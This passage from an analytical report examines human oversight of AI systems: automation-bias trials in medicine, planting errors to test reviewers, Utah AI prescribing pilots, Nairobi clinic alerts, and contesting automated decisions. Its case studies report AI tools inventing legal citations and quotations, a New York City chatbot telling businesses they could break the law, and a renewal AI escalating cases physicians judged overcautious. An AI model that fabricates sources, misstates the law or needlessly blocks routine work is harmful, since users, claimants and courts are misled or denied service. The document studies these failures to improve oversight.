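Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this idea with 13,917 Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned people to five versions of a symptom-checking agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether the first five possibilities included the diagnosis the person reported receiving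 from a health professional.

The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the version led by the user. Accuracy was 77.5% for versions that used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history and 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a sample of 517 cases, the agents' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Those clinicians could not question or examine the patient, so the comparison does not show that the agent would outperform a doctor in a consultation.

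This is good evidence that a model can recover information that users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the agent's diagnoses, not what people did after reading them. In the British trial, most of the loss came after the relevant condition had appeared on the screen. An interview might still reduce that loss if it leads to a shorter and more accurate list, but a study would have to measure users' decisions to find out.

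In the trial *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, participants first guess unaided what is wrong and what care they need, then use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. Because the researchers record the first guess, they can separate people whom the model corrected from people whom it misled. The registry entry from the trial's sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists an enrolment of 6,360 and a completion date of July 2025.

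### When physicians and students have a model

Medical training should make it easier to describe a case fully and judge a model's answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model improves the diagnostic reasoning of 50 American physicians, 26 of them senior and 24 still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use the model as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources.

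According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30 points), so the model was probably better on these cases, but by an uncertain amount.

Other trials found larger benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, who have more to gain than practising physicians. Students with a model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The benefit was especially large for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the students with a model and none of the others diagnosed correctly.

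*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting that training or working more collaboratively increases the benefit. These tests all used invented or simulated patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a study in real clinics in Kenya, found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

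The average benefit in such trials depends heavily on how often the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved accuracy and incorrect advice lowered it below the level people reached without advice. A trial with an accurate model can therefore show a large benefit even if participants accept every error the model makes.

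To study those errors directly, researchers have to introduce some deliberately, as in the trial where AI-trained physicians reasoned worse with wrong suggestions than with error-free ones. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, emphasises that the physicians were free to ignore the model. About 30% never consulted it, so its wrong advice could not have misled them. If the whole difference between the groups came from the 70% who did consult it, the average harm to their reasoning was about 1.4 times that difference.

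### Knee scans and mammograms

Some of the most detailed evidence on automation bias among professionals concerns software that analyzes medical images. This software is not a language model, but clinicians who use it must similarly decide whether to accept a machine's conclusion.

Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with a diagnosis from software and once without it, two weeks apart. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made when using the software to automation bias. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the head of a compliance firm cites this figure as an example of how the AI Act's provision on automation bias can fail.

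Taken alone, the percentage makes the software look worse than the full result does. Across 8,000 readings, the clinicians made about 1,024 mistakes without the software and 290 with it. In 132 of those 290, the software was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it. The software corrected 833 readings, more than six times those 132.

In the published counts, the software was right on 90.9% of readings. The clinicians were right on 87.2% without it and 96.4% with it, so together they did better than either did alone, which is Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. The invented benefits office failed to meet that standard. When a clinician had been right and the software was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer about 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the caseworkers.

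Some of the 132 mistakes may not have been due to automation bias. In about 64 readings, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the software's diagnosis was wrong. People evidently changed their minds about difficult scans between sessions, and some would have gone from right to wrong whatever the software suggested.

The clinicians did not notice that the software had affected them. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. An auditor who asked the office's caseworkers whether they ever accept bad drafts might also be told no, and learn very little from the answer.

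*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
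|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The knee clinicians may have done better because they saw how confident the software was, and because the researchers had shown them examples of its errors and told them not to rely on it completely. The radiologists had instead just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot show which of these conditions mattered.

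### When errors become rare

In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A deployed system should be wrong much less often, and reviewers may become worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Bauer asserts that people's ability to oversee a system declines precisely when the system is good. He bases a theory of legal liability on this claim but does not measure the decline.

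Research on rare targets supports at least part of the claim. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later examined the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The experiment shows that trained people doing their real jobs can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but it did not involve AI, and finding a tumour differs from finding a mistake in a paragraph.

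Suppose something similar happens at the benefits office. With the original assistant, 40 of 200 drafts a week are wrong, and caseworkers who check carefully catch 24 of them. A better assistant gets four wrong, but the caseworkers grow less alert and catch only 30% of the errors. They now miss about three errors a week instead of 16, so claimants are better off, but the 50 hours of checking each week prevent about one wrong decision instead of 24. The office could keep citing that review as its main safeguard long after the assistant's accuracy had begun to provide most of the protection.

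Telling reviewers how accurate the model is may not solve this. If the model is right 98% of the time, an accurate figure gives them a reason to check its output less carefully. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* registers a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 in which part of the intervention anchors physicians on the model's baseline accuracy.

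Airports test their screeners more directly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. The office could likewise put known errors into a few drafts each week, as long as it removes them before any letter goes out. Caseworkers might resent this, and it would teach them to find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. But the office would have a current estimate of how often its reviewers catch errors.

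### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Laws and company policies, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, often rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, oversight makes faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

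The trials support the first part of this argument only in some settings. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were poor overseers, but the clinicians in the knee trial were fairly good ones, and patients would have received worse diagnoses if the software had decided alone. An organisation that has not measured its own reviewers' performance doesn't know which group they resemble.

Trials cannot settle whether human oversight legitimises bad systems, because that depends on what an agency would have done without it. For example, a benefits office might be unwilling to let software refuse rent support by itself, and buy an assistant only because a caseworker signs each letter. If the signature turns out to be a formality, claimants face the kind of automated refusal that the office had considered unacceptable. The caseworker is also the easiest person to blame when something goes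 wrong.

Even reviewers who take the job seriously can be working in conditions that make it hard to do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the marks a language model had given to 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every mark, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on weaknesses they knew the model had.

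Faas and colleagues also draw on Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, in which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. A caseworker with forty claims waiting may have the formal power to overrule a draft and intend to overrule any that is wrong, but lack the time to find the errors.

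Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, try to defend oversight by defining it more precisely, as a deliberate activity that people must be assigned, trained and equipped to carry out. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, by detecting errors, or by working with the system so well that the two together outperform either alone. The last is the hardest because the overseer must also avoid spoiling good output.

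They also divide the work among at least three layers. At the benefits office, a caseworker would correct individual drafts. An analyst would look across thousands of claims for patterns, such as repeated mistakes about length of residence, and have the assistant changed. A compliance officer would use complaints and records to enforce the office's legal duties. The analyst could find an error that looks unremarkable in any single file, even if the caseworkers had stopped noticing it.

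In this framework, Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's case. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. Green would let an agency use human oversight if it had evidence that the oversight works, and would require public review before the agency adopted the system. The two positions differ mainly in emphasis. Green wants the institution to justify using the system at all, while Gaube and colleagues concentrate on organizing the people around a system already in use.

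The framework is a proposal, illustrated with examples from several fields but not tested by comparing organisations that follow it with organisations that don't. Its weakness in practice is that an office could fill in a three-layer diagram as easily as it could write that "a trained caseworker reviews every draft". The framework's definition of effectiveness is more useful than the diagram, because an office that accepts the definition has to show how much harm its reviewers prevent.

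### When people should defer to the model

If a model is better than the people who review it, their corrections may do more harm than good. Where an auditor can compare people with the model alone, the results vary widely:

| Trial and measure | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people without it |
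| Bean and colleagues, right health service | No significant difference between groups; 43% overall | No significant difference between groups; 43% overall | 56.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, knee scans | 87.2% | 96.4% | 90.9% |

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found similarly mixed results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

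This is a serious argument for deference. If reviewers reject more right answers than wrong ones, requiring a person to make every decision means that some patients miss the right diagnosis and some claimants don't get their rent. For these people, review is riskier than deference, though its defenders often call it the cautious choice. Reviewers in the invented office did reject more right answers than wrong ones, and the office would have made more right decisions by signing every draft unread.

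The figure for a model working alone can be misleading, because in the first two trials the model received a complete written case. Someone had already asked the questions, picked out the symptoms and described them clearly. Members of the public given the same information often failed to pass it on to the model. A physician who deferred to the model would still have to gather that information, and the model's score on prepared cases does not show how good its answers would be if she gathered it badly.

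A model that is accurate on one question may be unreliable on a related one. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time but chose the right service less than half the time, so a patient would have reason to defer to it about the condition but not about the service. An office that defers to an assistant on every claim stops recording what its caseworkers would have decided, and may not notice when an update makes the assistant worse than they are.

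How much people defer to a model can instead vary with the case. In the knee trial, clinicians using the software were 100% accurate when its output was close to either extreme, but in part of the middle range they did worse with it than without it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed hiding the software's diagnosis wherever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure by recombining answers from the two sessions they had already run, so the rule still needs testing on new scans and readers. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explore the related strategy of withholding selected predictions, because clinicians may rely too heavily on a system that is less accurate for some groups of patients.

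The benefits office could apply the same idea by claim type. It could use closed claims to compare the assistant alone, caseworkers alone and caseworkers with drafts. If the assistant alone did best on simple housing claims, caseworkers could approve those drafts and review only a sample. If it did worst on claims from self-employed people, caseworkers could decide those claims without seeing a draft. The comparison would have to count wrongful refusals separately from other errors.

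## Monitoring records and reported failures in real use

A comparison on closed claims describes the assistant and the caseworkers as they were at the time. Afterwards, the provider may update the model, the benefit rules may change, and caseworkers get used to seeing good drafts. The office can follow these changes in its software's records, but most of those records have both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

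### What the records could mean

| Record | Comforting explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers override 2% of drafts | The drafts are nearly always right | Caseworkers approve them unread |
| They change few words | The drafts need little correction | They have no time to edit |
| They open the source under most drafts | They check the rule before signing | They open the page but don't read it |
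| They spend 12 minutes on a claim | They read the file | The claim stays open while they do something else |
| They ask the assistant the same question again | They doubt the first answer | They rephrase until they get the answer they want |
| Experts agree with 97% of sampled decisions | The decisions are good | The experts saw the drafts too, and made the same mistakes |

A change in a monitored rate is often easier to interpret than the rate itself. If overrides drop from 8% to 2% in the week of a model update, the new model is probably better. If they fall gradually over three months while the model and the kinds of claim stay the same, caseworkers may have stopped looking. Averages can also hide problems. Ten claims at two minutes and one at 112 minutes average 12 minutes, so the office should count the claims that took two minutes or less.

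Expert review is the most informative of the six because it compares the decision with someone else's judgement. This works only if the expert decides from the file before she sees the draft. The office should choose most of the sample at random and add claims of the kinds it worries about, such as those from self-employed people. It has to report the added claims separately, or they will distort the overall error rate.

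### Planting errors

Planting known errors in drafts can show whether a low override rate comes from good advice or inattentive reviewers. Suppose two offices each handle 200 claims a week and override 2% of the drafts. Each office plants 50 errors over ten weeks. Caseworkers catch 40 in the first office and 10 in the second.

Dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught gives a rough estimate of the share of ordinary drafts that are wrong. In the first office this is 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%, and caseworkers miss about one wrong draft a week. In the second it is 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%, and they miss about 16 a week. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rates are imprecise (the 95% intervals are 67 to 89% and 11 to 33%), but they are precise enough to distinguish these two offices.

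The estimate assumes that every override corrected a real error and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An office can make the planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the assistant made on earlier claims.

If the software failed to remove a planted error before a letter went out, the office would have harmed a claimant just to measure something. Planting errors in live clinical care is hard to justify because a doctor may act on advice within seconds. Closed or simulated cases are safer but less like ordinary work.

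Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not where. If managers use the results to punish individuals, caseworkers have good reason to warn each other about the planted errors. If planting errors makes caseworkers more alert, that effect may disappear when the planting stops, so the last measured catch rate could overstate the share of errors they catch in the following months.

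### What a sample without errors can rule out

When reviewers find no serious error in a sample, the true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all cases contains a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | 95% upper bound |
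|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 60% of them, as a caseworker's careful check does in the running example, the bound for 100 cases rises to about 5% and the bound for 500 to about 1%. It also assumes that later cases resemble the sample and that nobody changes the system, so after a model update the office can't simply add the new cases to the old count.

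### AI acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

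Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this as a weekly review, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), drawing on the company's post, puts the sample at 10% each month. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. To reach the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

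If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is 3%. But this bound applies to the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it. The physicians' disagreements with the AI are better evidence about the AI itself. If they agreed with it on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be 2 to 11%, but the percentage alone doesn't separate minor disagreements, such as over the strength of a cream, from serious ones, such as over a drug that a pregnant patient should avoid.

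If there were no serious errors in 500 cases, the bound would fall to 0.6%, which still allows for serious errors with up to 60 patients in every 10,000. If the 500 include the first 100, the AI will have acted alone on only 400 of them, and the bound for those is about 0.7%. That may be acceptable for mild acne, since most errors with a cream are reversible, but the same evidence would be weak for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

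The sample in the third stage could easily miss rare errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, two of them seriously wrong, and physicians review a random 10%. They have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the errors in a given month, and about 72% over six months. Reviewing every reported side effect should raise these chances, if patients recognise and report them.

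Nolla Health also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), and the company says clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations more than 96% of the time. Neither figure shows how serious the disagreements were, or whether the clinicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's.

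Utah receives monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring its own activities, though it may share data with state-vetted outside auditors. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, so the company has a financial reason to look for errors.

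### Prescription renewals and the direction of disagreement

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to process renewals of drugs that a clinician had previously prescribed. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered 69% of those escalations appropriate.

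Out of 1,000 requests, about 65 would be renewals where the physician wanted more information, and about 87 would be escalations the physician thought overcautious. The overall agreement rate of about 85% counts both kinds of disagreement equally, although the renewals matter more for safety and the escalations mostly take extra time. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, a physician might have agreed with a renewal that she would have refused after talking to the patient.

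*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than 100% agreement, because physicians disagree about borderline cases. But agreement doesn't establish that the shared answers were right. The state has since added outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports.

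JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a plan for clinicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting by class is sensible because a clean record with one kind of drug is weak evidence of safety with another, but even 250 clean cases would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate in each class. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A clinician still had to authorise every prescription then, so this record again reflects the AI and its reviewers together.

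### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found a way to interpret its override rate without planting errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during a visit. AI Consult shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning she must acknowledge. She can then change her decision or keep it.

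Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the clinicians without it, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings but not showing them.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last warning was red. At first this was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who didn't. Managers checked the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

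For the main period of the study, 108 outside physicians rated visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3%). The published figures imply treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance. An auditor testing the same software that month would have reached a much less favourable conclusion.

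Clinicians were sometimes right to override a warning. The physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where a red warning about treatment remained, and in 33.6% where the light was green, so a clinician could not safely treat green as approval. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A manager who pressed clinicians to clear every red warning about tests would therefore have had no evidence that this improved their choices.

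The expert ratings were also uncertain, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their agreement scored 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement. The physicians saw only the visit records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

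The effect on patients is less clear. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. In an earlier audit of 100 random cases, it found no unsafe output in the 99 it could analyse. The rate of unsafe output could still be as high as 3%, which at 400,000 visits a year would be 12,000 visits with unsafe advice.

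### What the public opens, and what it hands over

Penda could coach its clinicians, but the provider of a public service mostly sees clicks and conversations. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. Participants clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

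The 1% is far below the 25.8% rate at which participants opened sources in Kim's online experiment. People looking up an actor's age have little reason to check, while Kim's participants had chosen to answer hard questions for money. The 1% also leaves out anyone who verifies a summary by clicking an ordinary result below it. Still, a provider that relies on links to protect its users should find out how many users open them.

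Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act out of line with their values. For example, a user might hand over her judgement by asking whether her partner is manipulative, accepting the verdict, and asking for the exact message to send.

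Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. These rates are low, but the number of conversations is very large. Users also rated conversations with this potential higher than others, so a provider that monitored only satisfaction could mistake them for successes.

The word "potential" matters because the log usually ends before the user does anything. The researchers could sometimes tell that someone had sent a message and regretted it, but only if the user came back and mentioned it. Other users might have ignored the advice or talked to a friend first. The benefits office can learn more about outcomes because it can connect each draft with the caseworker's decision and any later appeal.

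### Invented citations in court

Some failures leave a public record because somebody else checked the work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the false decisions after being questioned about them.

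The missing check was to look up each case in a source other than ChatGPT. Auditors of the firm could have foreseen the failure by asking what would happen if a busy lawyer skipped that step. But Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They have no employer to audit their use of a chatbot, so its provider has to foresee the problem, and perhaps so do courts, which could offer a free way to check citations. Answers from specialised software need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17 to 33% of the time.

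The count of AI hallucination cases rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025)). It now seems to be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

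He may be right, but some of the decline could come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, up to 254 of those 944 were missing from the database in mid-December 2025, and the counts for the latest quarters may also grow as more cases are found. Better models might also make fewer obvious mistakes but still misdescribe real cases, and a judge can't detect that kind of error just by confirming that the case exists.

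The database doesn't record how many filings were prepared with AI help, so it can't show how often such filings go wrong. If there were 10,000 in the third quarter, 376 cases would be 3.8% of them, but if there were a million, they would be less than 0.04%. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the AI use more than in passing, usually finding that someone had relied on false material, so errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly corrected are left out. He doesn't consider the number of cases large.

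Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error, because the opposing party has a reason to check every citation. Nobody has a similar reason to check a caseworker's draft before it goes to a claimant.

### A consultant's report and a city's chatbot

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report concerned a computer system that helps impose penalties on jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic work that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version listed 127 sources, down from 141, and disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o.

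Neither the firm nor the department appears to have checked the references and quotations against the originals before publication. At five minutes each, checking all 141 sources would have taken less than 12 hours. If the 14 sources later removed were all false, checking 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one. An auditor of Deloitte's process could easily have foreseen this failure, which resembled the one in *Mata v. Avianca* two years earlier. The department could have made the check a condition of payment.

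In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the journalist Colin Lecher reported that it had wrongly told landlords that they need not accept tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash.

A business owner came to an official city website to find out what the law was, so the city's checks mattered more than any she could do herself. The city's lawyers could have written a few dozen common questions on housing, wages and payments and compared the chatbot's answers with the rules, as testers do before a release. An audit that considered affected people would also have shown that those most likely to be harmed, such as tenants and waiters, would never see the conversation. The usual monitoring might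 not have helped, because a landlord who gets the answer he hoped for has no reason to mark it as unhelpful.

### When a failure has to be reported

Public collections of reported failures depend on someone, such as a journalist, a judge or a reader with a complaint, making each failure public. The failure in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, became known because a passenger took the airline to a tribunal. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened.

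A serious incident is one in which a system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

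The words "or indirectly" mean that the definition can cover incidents in which a person acts on a system's output. If the benefits assistant systematically miscounted how long foreign claimants had been resident, the incident could still fall within the definition even though caseworkers signed the refusals. A single refusal caused by a wrong date might not qualify, even if the claimant lost her home, unless it breached one of the obligations the definition covers.

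The European Commission's draft guidance explains what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causation, and when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The duty to report incidents will begin on the same delayed dates as the other rules for high-risk systems.

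Mandatory reports should reveal failures that no journalist finds, but their number will be as hard to interpret as Charlotin's count unless providers also disclose how much people use their systems. A provider may have many reports because its customers look for errors. Reporting also depends on somebody recognising the harm. A caseworker who signs a wrong refusal believes it is right, and the log records an approved draft, so the first person to notice the error may be the claimant.

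## Appeals, complaints and the right to contest an output

A claimant who notices an error has less to go on than the caseworker who missed it. The caseworker could read the assistant's draft, open the file and look up the rule, but the claimant has only a letter and may not know that software played any part in the refusal. Even if she can prove that the draft was wrong, she goes without her rent money until someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews her case.

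### Disputing a decision or adapting to it

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she may accept its view of her finances, pay off a debt and apply again, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the bank has misjudged her, she can turn to contestation, which requires evidence that will make the bank change its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) observe in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that research on explaining models has concentrated on recourse.

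Confusing recourse with contesting a decision can cost a claimant money. Suppose the benefits office pays rent support only to people who have lived in the city for 24 months. A claimant has lived there for 26, but the assistant took the date from her newest lease and counted 14. If the office writes to tell her that she will qualify in ten months, it offers her recourse when she needs to contest the decision. If she waits, she loses ten months of support she was already entitled to.

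### What it takes to prove a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards, and distinguish three versions of it.

- The normatively correct decision matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one her true circumstances justify, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept. If the bank lends whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%, an applicant with an 85% chance should get the loan, even if she later defaults.
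- The actual decision comes from the bank's model and the bank's records, either of which may be wrong.

A loan decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one the bank would make if it knew whether the applicant would repay. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the one the bank would make if it knew the probability of repayment that her circumstances imply. Suppose an applicant's circumstances imply an 85% chance of repayment, but the model gives her only 70% because the records still list a debt she has paid off, and the bank refuses her. Her refusal is epistemically contestable. Another applicant's circumstances do imply 70%, and the bank refuses her too, but she would have repaid. Her refusal is normatively contestable, though she will struggle to prove it, because nobody can observe the repayment of a loan that the bank never made.

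The usual explanations of a model's output give an applicant limited help in contesting it. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as €20 more income a month. The applicant may object that €20 cannot matter and that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the other person rather than rejecting her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common kinds of explanation. Even when the applicant's intuitions are correct, these explanations establish only that the model makes a mistake on her case or a similar one, which is true of most models.

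They identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The first is a wrong fact in the record, if correcting it would reverse the decision. The second is a relevant fact the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce early drafts and the document's version history. The third is disagreement among equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity.

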